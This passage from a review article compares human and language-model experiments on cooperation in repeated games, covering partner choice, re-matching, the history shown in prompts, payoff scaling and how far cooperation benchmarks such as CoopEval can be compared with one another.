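The findings conflict less than they appear to. A group of 24 contains 276 pairs, so even with five changes per player per round, players in Wang and colleagues' main experiment could alter at most 120 pairs, or 43%. That is below the range in which Shirado and colleagues found a decline. In a smaller experiment with different payoffs, however, Wang and colleagues let players make 23 changes a round, enough to reconsider every possible partner, and cooperation was about the same as with five changes.

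Consent is the most likely reason. Under Shirado and colleagues' rule, one randomly chosen member of each pair that comes up decides whether the two are linked. Suppose cooperators always want to avoid defectors and defectors always want to join cooperators. A defector who decides then creates the link, and a cooperator who decides removes it, so in the long run half of all cooperator-defector pairs will be linked, whatever the update rate. If new links also need the other member's consent, cooperators refuse them and links between cooperators and defectors gradually disappear.

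The table shows the expected share of cooperator–defector pairs that are linked after five rounds of updating, starting from 20%.

| Update rate | One player can create a link | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 15% |
| 70% | 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 50% | 1% |

Faster updating protects cooperators if they can refuse new links, but exposes them to defectors more quickly if they cannot. The calculation does not produce a peak at 70% because it holds people's willingness to make and cut links constant, whereas people in the experiment became choosier as they gained partners. Shirado and colleagues emphasize the rise and fall more than the exact location of the peak, and they expected different results if links required mutual consent.

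Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, compared slow and fast updating where links required mutual consent. Groups of 12 began fully linked and played at least 25 rounds. Cooperation was somewhat higher with fast updating, but the difference was not significant. This is consistent with the flattening that Wang and colleagues observed, and gives no sign that fast updating reduces cooperation when players can refuse a link.

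A peak may therefore appear only when players cannot turn down new partners. An experiment could test this directly by varying both the update rate and whether players can turn down new partners, while keeping the payoffs and the players' experience constant.

### What a link is worth

In a fixed pair, a player cannot avoid the game, so only differences between payoffs matter. If players can cut links, the absolute payoffs matter too, because a player compares them with the zero points earned without a link.

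| Experiment | Cooperator linked to a cooperator | Cooperator linked to a defector | Defector linked to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues; Shirado and colleagues | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, standard payoffs | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| Wang and colleagues, changed payoffs | +4 | −5 | −1 |

Under Wang and colleagues' standard payoffs, a cooperator lost only 1 point from a defecting partner but gained 4 from a new cooperating partner. Players with a limited number of changes therefore preferred to add cooperators rather than remove defectors. Only 10% of changes cut a link, and when players could update after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' link proposals. Cooperators and defectors still partly separated, mainly because cooperators avoided new links with defectors and defectors rarely proposed links to cooperators.

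In some groups, almost everyone ended up linked to everyone else. Players in these groups missed no opportunities by cutting a link, because there was hardly anyone left to add. But when a few people began to defect late in the game, cooperators mostly defected in response instead of cutting links to them, and defection spread.

With the changed payoffs, players lost more points from a defecting partner than they gained from a new cooperating one, and two defectors lost points by staying linked. Cutting links rose to 22% of the changes players made to their links. In seven of nine games, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to players' greater willingness to cut off defectors.

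However, the changed payoffs also altered the dilemma itself. In rescaled terms, the temptation g fell from 1 to 0.6, while the loss ℓ rose from 0.67 to 0.8. The lower temptation could have raised cooperation even without partner choice. Wang and colleagues also ran fixed networks with the changed payoffs, and cooperation was significantly higher in all their dynamic networks than in these fixed ones. Partner choice clearly helped under the new payoffs, but comparing cooperation between the two sets of payoffs mixes its effect with that of the changed dilemma.

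Bednarik and colleagues (2014), in *Costs for switching partners reduce network dynamics but not cooperative behaviour*, charged players for new links. Players became much less willing to break links, and when the charge was high, the networks hardly changed, yet cooperation remained as high as before. The threat of losing a partner can apparently sustain cooperation even if players seldom carry it out.

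The number of links that change is a poor measure of how much partner choice people have. Networks changed little in both Rand and colleagues' viscous condition and Bednarik and colleagues' experiment, but for different reasons. In the viscous condition, few pairs came up for updating, so people could not act against most defectors. In Bednarik and colleagues' experiment, people usually chose not to act against defectors, but they could have, so the threat of losing a partner remained.

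In theory, linking costs could even help cooperation. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* describes a model in which widespread cooperation makes it worthwhile to link to people indiscriminately, which eventually lets defectors in. Costly links discourage indiscriminate linking. Participants were similarly eager for partners in the early rounds of Shirado and colleagues' experiment, where links were free.

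### Reputation and separate choices

Partner choice usually comes with information about other people's past behaviour, so it is unclear which of the two raises cooperation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed et al., 2018) reports an experiment with 2,675 people that varied both. Some players were in fixed networks and others could change their links, and players had different amounts of information about each other's reputations. The ability to change links raised overall cooperation, but reputation information did not, even though people used it to choose partners.

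Gallo and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because cooperation fell significantly when a player's recorded actions did not always match what the player had intended. But uncertainty about intentions differs from having no information about strangers. Someone who knows nothing about potential partners can still leave a current partner who defects, but leaving is riskier if the defection might have been an accident. When records were unreliable, players in Gallo and colleagues' fast-changing networks were less likely to cut off people with poor records and more likely to offer them new links.

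Partner choice also matters less when players can treat each partner differently. In the network experiments by Rand, Wang, Shirado and Gallo and their colleagues, a player had to cooperate with all partners or defect against all, so the only way to punish one partner without hurting the others was to cut the link. When Melamed and colleagues let players choose separately for each partner, cooperation was as high in fixed networks as in changing ones. Some of the advantage of partner choice in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from requiring players to treat all their partners the same way.

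Partner choice can affect the cooperation rate an experiment measures even when players can change only some of their partners. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, found that when people could change some of their links, they also cooperated more in the links they could not change.

### Who gains from partner choice?

Partner choice should reward people who were cooperative to begin with, but it also gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. To separate these effects, Serdarevic, Strømland and Tjøtta (2021), in *It pays to be nice*, classified people before the repeated game began by asking how much each would contribute in response to every possible contribution by a partner. They classified people who contributed little whatever the partner did as free riders, and those who contributed a lot or roughly matched the partner as cooperators.

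Everyone then played 20 rounds of a two-person game in groups of five or nine. Some groups formed pairs by mutual consent and others at random. Because the groups had an odd number of members, one person sat out each round and earned nothing. Two players who each contributed all 10 of their points earned 14 each. Someone who contributed all 10 to a partner who gave nothing still earned 7, which was better than sitting out.

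Cooperators earned more and free riders earned less when people could choose their partners than when they were paired at random. With partner choice, cooperators also earned more than free riders and sat out less often. One person sat out under random pairing too, so exclusion alone cannot explain the difference. Average earnings across all participants rose only in the groups of nine, so cooperators sometimes benefited without a clear gain for the whole group.

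Serdarevic and colleagues gave people information only about their own previous partners, not about how potential partners had treated others. A free rider could therefore start over with someone new. But the groups were small, so few new partners were available, and the results may not carry over to a large anonymous pool.

### Counting players or interactions

The cooperation rate can reasonably be calculated per player or per interaction. The per-player rate is the share of players who cooperate, while the per-interaction rate counts a player's action once for every partner who receives it. The two rates are equal if everyone has the same number of partners. When players choose their partners, cooperators can end up with more partners than defectors, which makes the per-interaction rate higher than the per-player rate.

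In a six-player example, A, B and C always cooperate and D, E and F always defect. At first, everyone is linked to everyone else. The players then cut links until the only ones left are those among A, B and C and those between A and D, B and E, and C and F. As in Rand and colleagues' game, a cooperator gives up 50 points per partner, and each partner gains 100.

| | Everyone linked | After cutting links |
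|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 15 | 6 |
| Cooperation per player | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperation per interaction | 50% | 75% |
| Links in which both cooperate | 20% | 50% |
| Total points earned by the group | 750 | 450 |

Nobody's behaviour has changed, but cooperation per interaction has risen from 50% to 75%, because each cooperator now has three partners and each defector only one. In general, if a share p of players cooperate, and cooperators have k₁ partners on average while defectors have k₂,

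cooperation per interaction = pk₁/(pk₁ + (1 − p)k₂).

Neither rate shows how well the group is doing. In this example, each cooperator has gone from losing 50 points to gaining 50, but the group's total has fallen by 40% because the cooperators now give nine gifts a round instead of 15.

Rand et al., Wang et al. and Shirado et al. all measured cooperation per player. In Shirado et al.'s experiment, cooperators tended to have more links than defectors by the last round, so cooperation per interaction would have been higher than the published rate. A per-player rate better measures how people decide, while a per-interaction rate measures how the average partner is treated.

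The same problem can arise in a game played in pairs if some people sit out rounds. In Serdarevic and colleagues' experiment, free riders missed more rounds than cooperators when people could choose partners. An average over all decisions would therefore give free riders less weight, and could rise even if nobody became more cooperative. Calculating each person's cooperation rate and then averaging those rates would avoid this.

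### Agents that learn when to leave

Researchers have also studied partner choice among reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* uses a fixed rule for keeping or changing partners. In other recent work that Russell and colleagues review, agents learned both the rule and how to play, and they came to respond to defection by looking for a new partner.

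Russell and colleagues used a simpler model to test whether a population would come to cooperate or keep defecting. Each agent plays a fixed sequence of moves, then repeats the last one indefinitely. If two partners' moves differ, both restart their sequences. Sequences that earn more than average become more common, much as they would if agents imitated their more successful neighbours.

With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and very patient agents, universal defection is the only equilibrium if sequences have only two moves. Longer sequences allow enough initial defection to protect later cooperation. As the maximum length increases, permanent defection dies out.

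The length of the hazing period affects how easily cooperation can get started. Consider agents that defect for h rounds and then cooperate, in competition with agents that always defect. If future rewards shrink by 10% per round, Russell and colleagues' formula shows how common the cooperative agents must be, as a share of these two types, to gain ground:

| Rounds of initial defection | Share needed to gain ground | Points lost compared with immediate cooperation |
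|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 13% |
| 4 | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | 9% | 43% |

A longer hazing period makes it easier for cooperators to displace permanent defectors, because cooperators lose less in each failed partnership relative to what they gain from a successful one. But it also delays cooperation. Russell and colleagues found that populations therefore tend to settle on longer hazing periods than would be best for them.

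## Experiments that change the pairing of language-model agents

Human participants remember earlier rounds and form impressions of their partners, whereas a language model usually has only the information in its prompt each round. A pairing rule can therefore affect the model's choice only through text, either a statement about future partners or a list of earlier moves. If neither has an effect, the choice reflects the model's default tendency to cooperate or defect. Because researchers control all of this text, they could separate influences that are hard to separate in people, but most experiments so far have changed several at once.

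### Fixed and changing co-players in CoopEval

The largest comparison, in *CoopEval*, covers six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts instructed each model to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, they also stated an 80% chance of another round and listed up to three past rounds.

The models played four games. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, so g and ℓ were both 1. The public goods game had three players and a return of 0.5. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant pays the lower claimant $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

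The table shows mean payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the last column, the record also included the games of the co-player's earlier partners.

| Game | One-shot | Fixed co-players | New co-players each round, record shown | New co-players each round, extended record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
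| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Re-matching lowered payoffs in every game. It eliminated the benefit of repetition in the traveler's dilemma, but most of the benefit remained in the trust game if the record was short.

These scores do not all measure cooperation in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the average payoff on this scale equals the cooperation rate. In the trust game, the two players' joint earnings depend only on whether the investor invests, so a score of 0.67 does not show how often trustees shared. In the traveler's dilemma, the average payoff is the lower of the two claims, so a pair with one high claim and one low claim scores the same as a pair that both make the low claim. The prisoner's dilemma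 figures of 77% and 41% are therefore easier to interpret than the averages of 0.59 and 0.32.

These experiments also allow a rough comparison with people. The payoffs are one tenth of Duffy and Ochs's, and an additional set of runs used the same continuation probability, 0.9. In those runs, the models cooperated 84% of the time with a fixed co-player and 32% of the time with new co-players whose record they saw. People cooperated 55% of the time with fixed partners and less than 20% of the time with new partners about whom they had some information. On this evidence, re-matching reduces cooperation among the models as a group at least as much as it does among people. The models showed this difference without practice games, whereas people's cooperation rates started out similar under both rules and diverged over many supergames.

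Individual models differed more when co-players changed. Their average payoffs across the four games ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 with fixed co-players, and from 0.20 to 0.40 with new co-players and the shorter record. Gemini without reasoning went from the highest payoff to the lowest (0.65 to 0.20), while Qwen's payoff fell the least (0.54 to 0.40).

A high payoff in the re-matched public goods game does not indicate cooperation. In the first round, before any agent had a record, models other than the two Geminis free-rode at rates of 50% to 100%. Over the whole game, Qwen earned the most, and the Geminis earned about as much as they would have if everyone had defected. The most likely explanation is that the Geminis contributed and the other models free-rode on their contributions.

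The researchers also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones. With fixed co-players, this raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.99. They did not run an equivalent simulation for the re-matched games, which lack the stable match-ups it needs. It is therefore unknown whether the gap between fixed and changing co-players would widen or close among the best-performing models.

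### The condition that is missing

When CoopEval replaced a fixed co-player with new ones, a model could no longer count on playing the same co-player again, and the history in its prompt now included the co-player's games with others. The re-matching prompt also nests one player's history inside another's and lists the points earned, while the fixed-partner prompt lists only the moves. Models may have cooperated less because a defection no longer had the same consequences, or because they used the complicated history poorly.

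A condition with new co-players and no record would help distinguish these explanations, but CoopEval does not include one. The one-shot score of 0.07 is not a substitute, because a one-shot game has no later rounds. If models in such a condition also scored about 0.07, the record would account for most of the cooperation that remains after re-matching. A score above 0.32 would mean that the record reduces cooperation.

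Showing agents a longer history may do harm. The two re-matching conditions differ only in how much of the past they show, and payoffs were lower with the longer history in all four games. Most of the difference comes from the trust game, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference was 5 percentage points, barely more than the reported uncertainty. More strikingly, models cooperated less with a co-player that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against co-players that had just defected.

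A record can influence models in the expected direction. *SODE* (2026), which gave each opponent a public score, found that models cooperated more with high-scoring opponents, and that reasoning models distinguished more sharply between high and low scorers than other models did. CoopEval's results are compatible with this, since models there also preferred cooperators to defectors, although they trusted newcomers more than either.

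Re-matched agents could still recognize one another, because each had a number. In one of CoopEval's sample prompts, the model faces Agent #10 twice in a row. Direct reciprocity was therefore still possible, although it rarely seems to have figured in the models' reasoning. CoopEval used GPT-5.2 to classify that written reasoning. The classifier sometimes found appeals to reciprocity in the fixed games but not in the re-matched ones, where 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what others intended.

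### More cooperation with a shorter future

In theory, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the continuation probability δ falls. In CoopEval's re-matched prisoner's dilemma, cooperation instead rose.

| Stated δ | Fixed co-player | New co-players, record shown | New co-players, extended record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

The pattern is steady only in the middle column. CoopEval describes it as counterintuitive, but the scoring method may explain much of it. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiment, instead of ending games at random, and they multiplied the weight of each successive round by δ. The lower δ is, the more the early rounds count. Over 15 rounds, the first three make up 66% of the score at δ = 0.7, 51% at 0.8 and 34% at 0.9.

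Cooperation with new co-players was probably highest in those early rounds, because models were most cooperative towards agents with no history. If they cooperated 60% of the time in the first three rounds and 20% afterwards, whatever δ the prompt stated, the weighted rates would be 46%, 40% and 34%, not far from the 54%, 41% and 32% in the table. With a fixed co-player, cooperation would not decline in this way, so reweighting the rounds would produce no trend, which fits the first column. Comparing the same round across the three values of δ would show whether δ changed the models' behaviour.

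Some models respond oddly to a stated probability that a match will end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. As the chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini models became less forgiving, as theory would suggest, while OpenAI's models became more forgiving. At 75%, the Gemini models defected.

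Chance is another possible explanation. CoopEval ran each combination only three times, and some results vary widely between similar settings. In the prisoner's dilemma with the extended record, Gemini without reasoning had a payoff of 0.89 when the prompt showed two rounds of history, 0.09 with three and 0.80 with four. The length of the history is unlikely to explain such a large drop and recovery. CoopEval's averages over many games and models are much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

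### Five small models and a shuffled opponent

People in the Brussels experiment cooperated about half as often with shuffled partners as with fixed ones, but Gao and Raffo found almost the reverse in five small open models. Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% to 50% when its opponent changed, and Llama's also rose. Gemma's fell only from 93% to 88%. Falcon's stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Qwen cooperated in every round of both.

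Each of these figures seems to come from a single game of 100 rounds. A difference of five points between two such games could easily arise by chance, even if every decision were independent of the last. Phi's rise of 22 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if its decisions were independent, but they were not. When two agents read their shared history, one early defection can lead to many rounds of mutual defection that might not occur in another run.

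The shuffled condition also removed the opponent's history and used an opponent with no memory. The effect of these changes can be seen in the payoffs. A cooperative choice takes 1 point from the player who makes it and gives the other player 3. An agent's total over 100 rounds is 100, plus 3 for each time its opponent cooperated, minus 1 for each time it cooperated itself. Phi's totals were 177 and 248 points, so three times the number of its opponent's cooperative choices, minus the number of its own, equals 77 and 148 respectively.

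| Phi agent | What it had to go on | Rounds in which it cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed condition, first agent | Full history | 28 |
| Fixed condition, its partner | Full history | 35 |
| Shuffled condition, first agent | Told that opponents change, no history of the opponent | 50 |
| Shuffled condition, its opponent | No memory | 66 |

The two Phi agents that read a full history cooperated least, and the one with no memory cooperated most. This suggests that Phi cooperated more because the history was removed, and that the change of partner had little effect. Telling an agent that its opponents would change may even have lowered cooperation, since the agent told this cooperated less often than its memoryless opponent. That would match the human pattern, but Gemma shows no sign of it. By the same calculation, the Gemma agent that expected new opponents cooperated in 88 rounds and its opponent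 in 86.

The prompt may have added to the confusion, because it described each model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies and then instructed it to choose only to maximise its points. A model that always cooperates under those instructions may not be reasoning about its partner at all.

### Redrawing a network every round

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the effect of keeping the same partners. It repeats, with language-model agents, a large human experiment in which each player occupies a position in a network and plays a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour. A player earns 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperate, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a neighbour who defects. The temptation g is 0.43 and the loss ℓ is zero,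 so this is a fairly mild dilemma.

In one condition the network stayed fixed, and in the other new links replaced the old ones every round, though each player kept the same number of neighbours. In both conditions, agents saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs from the previous round, so the amount of history they saw hardly differed. The researchers used a lattice, where all 625 players had four neighbours, and an uneven network of 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. For the rewired networks, they reused the exact sequence of links from the human experiment.

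| Network | People, fixed | People, redrawn | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

On both networks, people cooperated about 8 points less when their neighbours kept changing. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice and 5 points more on the uneven network. Each network had hundreds of agents, so these differences are unlikely to come from a few unusual ones. But agents in a network influence each other, so each network is closer to a single observation.

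Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 because, of the nine open models they first tried on the fixed lattice, its cooperation came closest to the human level. That selection did not involve the redrawn networks, so it cannot explain the mixed response to them. But it does mean the result may not carry over to the other eight models, whose cooperation rates differed widely.

Groups with similar average cooperation can also behave differently. On the fixed lattice, Llama 4 agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people who had just defected. The agents differed much less from one another than people did. The paper's main text does not say whether the agents knew that their neighbours would change. If they did not, they could hardly have reacted to the prospect of new neighbours, and any effect of rewiring must have come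 through the choices they saw.

### Agents that can leave

Two further studies let agents end a partnership, but both allowed it in every condition, so neither can show what difference it makes.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory about human evolution, that repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation only when combined. Six copies of a model formed two teams of three and played prisoner's dilemma matches of several rounds. Either player could end a match early. In the "repeated interaction" condition, each agent played every other agent and sought the highest personal score. In the "group competition" condition, agents played only the rival team and sought the highest team score. In the combined condition, each agent played every other agent and pursued both goals.

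| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. First-round cooperation followed the same pattern, reaching 39% for Qwen3 and 43% for Phi-4. Tonini and Galke call this one-shot cooperation because agents did not yet know whom they were facing, although a match could continue after that round.

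All three conditions had repeated matches, so the comparison does not test pairing as the labels suggest. The important differences were in the agents' goals and opponents. With the prompt's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent trying to maximize its team's score should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, so it faces no dilemma in these matches. Only the combined condition included matches between teammates, and they account for most of the increase for Qwen3 and Phi-4. The same incentive may explain the first-round results, because two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates.

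*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) let eight agents rewire their network over 16 rounds. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour and gave each of them 10 cents, the same benefit-to-cost ratio as in the human experiments by Rand and colleagues. After each round, agents could drop a neighbour or add a new one, knowing that agent's last choice.

When all eight agents used the same model, Mistral always cooperated and Llama 3 nearly always did. Phi-3 cooperated between 32% and 43% of the time, depending on the starting network, and Gemma 3 between 19% and 76%. Networks of Mistral or Llama 3 agents gained links, while networks of Gemma 3 agents tended to lose them. Without a fixed network for comparison, we cannot tell whether the chance to rewire made any of these agents more cooperative.

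Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation in one type of network to its random structure, but the number of neighbours is a simpler explanation. When they mixed the four models, agents in that network started with 2.5 neighbours on average, compared with 6.25 in the least cooperative network. Cooperating in the first round therefore cost about 13 cents in the former and 31 cents in the latter, out of a starting budget of a dollar. Agents that could not afford to cooperate had to defect, which may account for some of the measured defection.

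The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the network. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 93% when asked to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when asked to maximise their own. The self-interested wording unexpectedly raised cooperation by 24 points, which is about as large as most of the pairing effects in this field.

### Stated rules, visible history and habit

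*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model reads about the future while keeping what it reads about the past the same. None of the experiments above does this, but *Coopshift* does not change partners. It tests seven families of small open models at three stages of training: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards.

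In one test, models saw the same invented history and read either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. Averaged over all the models, telling them that another round was likely raised cooperation by 3 points in a donation version of the prisoner's dilemma, changed it by less than a point in a public goods game, and raised restraint by 15 points in a game about sharing a limited resource. The effects varied considerably between model families.

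A second test used the public goods game, with histories from real games between the models. This time the researchers left the history out of some prompts. The table shows how often models contributed.

| Training stage | Prompt about the future | History shown | History hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | Another round likely | 42% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | Final round | 36% | 52% |
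| Further trained | Another round likely | 41% | 63% |
| Further trained | Final round | 35% | 47% |

Text showing the history lowered contributions by 12 to 22 points, and text announcing the final round lowered them by 6 to 17. The effect of history in the final round is less certain because it varied widely between model families. It is also more revealing, because a player who cares only about points should ignore the past in a final round. Models that still react to it are responding to how others behaved, as people do.

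Showing models more history can raise or lower their cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw between zero and 80 past rounds. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 36% of the time with no history and 100% with one round, and Gemma 3 12B rose from 3% to 100%. Six of the seven models stayed above 90% as the history grew from one round to ten, but GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% to 23%. An experiment that removes the history when it shuffles partners could therefore raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model and on how many rounds it would otherwise have seen.

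Some models hardly react to the structure of the game. In the trust games of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), only Claude clearly sent and returned more money when the game was repeated. ChatGPT-4 returned more but sent about the same, and Bard behaved much the same in one-shot and repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates of 20% to 50% are usual for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all.

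Such habits limit what a pairing experiment can detect. A model that always cooperates, like Qwen in Gao and Raffo's game, gives the same result under every pairing rule. That result is little evidence of how the model would treat a stranger if the temptation to defect were greater. CoopEval may have found a large effect partly because its models defected in one-shot games and cooperated with fixed co-players, so their cooperation had plenty of room to vary with the pairing rule.

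Whether models respond to pairing as people do therefore depends on the model. The recent models in CoopEval responded at least in the same direction as people. Llama 4 responded as people do on one network but not on the other, and the small models that Gao and Raffo tested mostly did not. The best-supported way that pairing could affect cooperation is through the history models see, because hiding or lengthening that history changes cooperation even when the partner stays the same. Statements about whether the game will continue have smaller and less predictable effects. The closest thing to a test of statements about who the next partner will be is a single game between two copies of Phi.

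## Why cooperation scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare

Researchers have no standard experiment for measuring how cooperative a language model is. Each benchmark (a test that several models take under the same rules) has its own game, pairing rule and opponents, and all three affect the score. A model can therefore look cooperative in one benchmark and selfish in another, even if it always acts the same way in the same situation.

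### How nine studies pair their players

Some researchers rule out repeat meetings, so that nobody can return a favour directly. In an early example, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) had societies of twelve agents play a donor game in which recipients got twice what donors gave up. All agents in a society used the same model. The top-earning half of each society survived into the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026) used a similar game to test whether public gossip about past behaviour can sustain cooperation among agents who never meet twice.

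Other experiments keep the same players together across rounds. In SILICA, the set of tests in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the group test of *SODE*, five copies of a model are paired in every possible combination, and each pair plays ten rounds without learning who their partners are. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has groups of six contribute to a shared pool for ten rounds. If the pool misses its target, a catastrophe might destroy everything the players have kept.

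Players face different kinds of partners in different studies. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), language models competed in tournaments alongside scripts such as tit-for-tat. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play each other in 22 games. The Concordia contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), placed agents from 25 teams in negotiations and group decisions with unfamiliar partners. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played seven supergames against either GPT-5.2 or other people.

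In the table, "not stated" means that the description of the method leaves a detail out, though an appendix may supply it.

| Study | Game | Who meets whom | Re-meeting probability | Known about the partner | How the game ends | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Donor game | New partner each round | 0, as described | Name, resources, recent conduct | After 12 rounds, undisclosed | Copies |
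| Zhu and colleagues | Donor game | New partner each round | 0, as described | Own experience only, or gossip too | Known last round, or no last round | Copies (implied) |
| SILICA | Prisoner's dilemma | Fixed pair | 1 | Last five rounds | After 10 rounds; disclosure not stated | Copies |
| *SODE*, group test | Prisoner's dilemma | All pairs among five agents | 1 within a match | Current match, anonymous totals from earlier ones | After 10 rounds; disclosure not stated | Copies, some with a cooperative persona |
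| *SODE*, other tests | Prisoner's dilemma | One fixed opponent, or a stranger once | 1, or no next round | Match history, or a score and short record | After 30 rounds, or 1 | Scripts, or invented strangers |
| Huynh and colleagues | Collective-risk game | Same six players | 1 | All past contributions | After 10 rounds, disclosed | Copies, other models or scripts |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Prisoner's dilemma | All pairs among 24 agents | 1 within a match | Up to 20 past moves | 10, 25 or 75% chance after each round, disclosed | Mostly scripts at first; also other models and copies |
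| He and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma and 21 others | All pairs of models, in two-player games | 1 within a game | Not stated | Not stated for the prisoner's dilemma | Other models, no copies |
| Smith and colleagues | Five kinds of social scenario | Tested agents join a prepared cast | Not stated | What others say and do | Not stated | Prepared agents, then other entrants |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Prisoner's dilemma | A person with GPT-5.2 or another person | 1 within a supergame | Current supergame, any chat | 20% chance after each round | People and GPT-5.2 |

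Some of these entries are less certain than they look. Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent ever faces a previous partner, but this is impossible if all twelve agents play in all twelve rounds. Agents alternate between giving and receiving each round, so the six that start as donors can only meet the six that start as recipients, and each agent would run out of new partners after six rounds. Unless agents sat out some rounds, some pairs must have met again.

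The game without a last round in Zhu and colleagues' study has a similar problem, since a finite group cannot play forever without repeating a pairing. They prove that agents cannot sustain cooperation in this game if they see only their own interactions, but contagion strategies like Kandori's might sustain it if pairs did repeat. The actual runs seem to have lasted only eight rounds. Agents decide only every other round, and those that never gave ended with an image score of −4, which implies four decisions each if each refusal lowers the score by one point.

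In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 started afresh in each supergame, but it is unclear from the description of the design whether people playing with other people also got new partners. When players could chat before every round, both cooperated in 83% of rounds between a person and GPT-5.2 and in 69% of rounds between two people. If human pairs stayed together throughout, the pairing rule could explain some of this difference. The longer chat window with GPT-5.2 (120 seconds, compared with 40 seconds between people) could also explain some of it.

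### What counts as a new partner

For a person, a new partner is somebody else. For a language model, it may be the same model with an empty prompt.

Anwar and Georgalos liken resetting GPT-5.2 before each supergame to pairing people with strangers, but the comparison holds only for the model, which had no memory of earlier supergames. Participants faced the same model seven times and could learn how it tended to play. Its tendency to cooperate in the first round was easy to spot, because it did so in at least 89% of supergames in every condition.

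Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three. People may have learned that GPT-5.2 was a safe partner, or just learned the game. The experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Because GPT-5.2 carried nothing from one participant to another, the reset kept participants as separate as turnpike matching between people would, but without needing a large session.

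Copies of a model are also more alike than people are, so a group of copies may contain no free riders or only free riders. When Huynh and colleagues grouped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with copies of itself, 99.7% of the players contributed exactly the same amount in every round. In Keser and van Winden's pools of human strangers, one person in five never contributed anything.

#### Memory

Leaving earlier rounds out of the prompt can weaken a partnership even when the partner stays the same. SILICA's agents see only the last five rounds, so by round 7 a defection in round 1 is no longer in the prompt, although the agent that defected is still playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros showed models up to 20 past moves in matches that could last 30 rounds.

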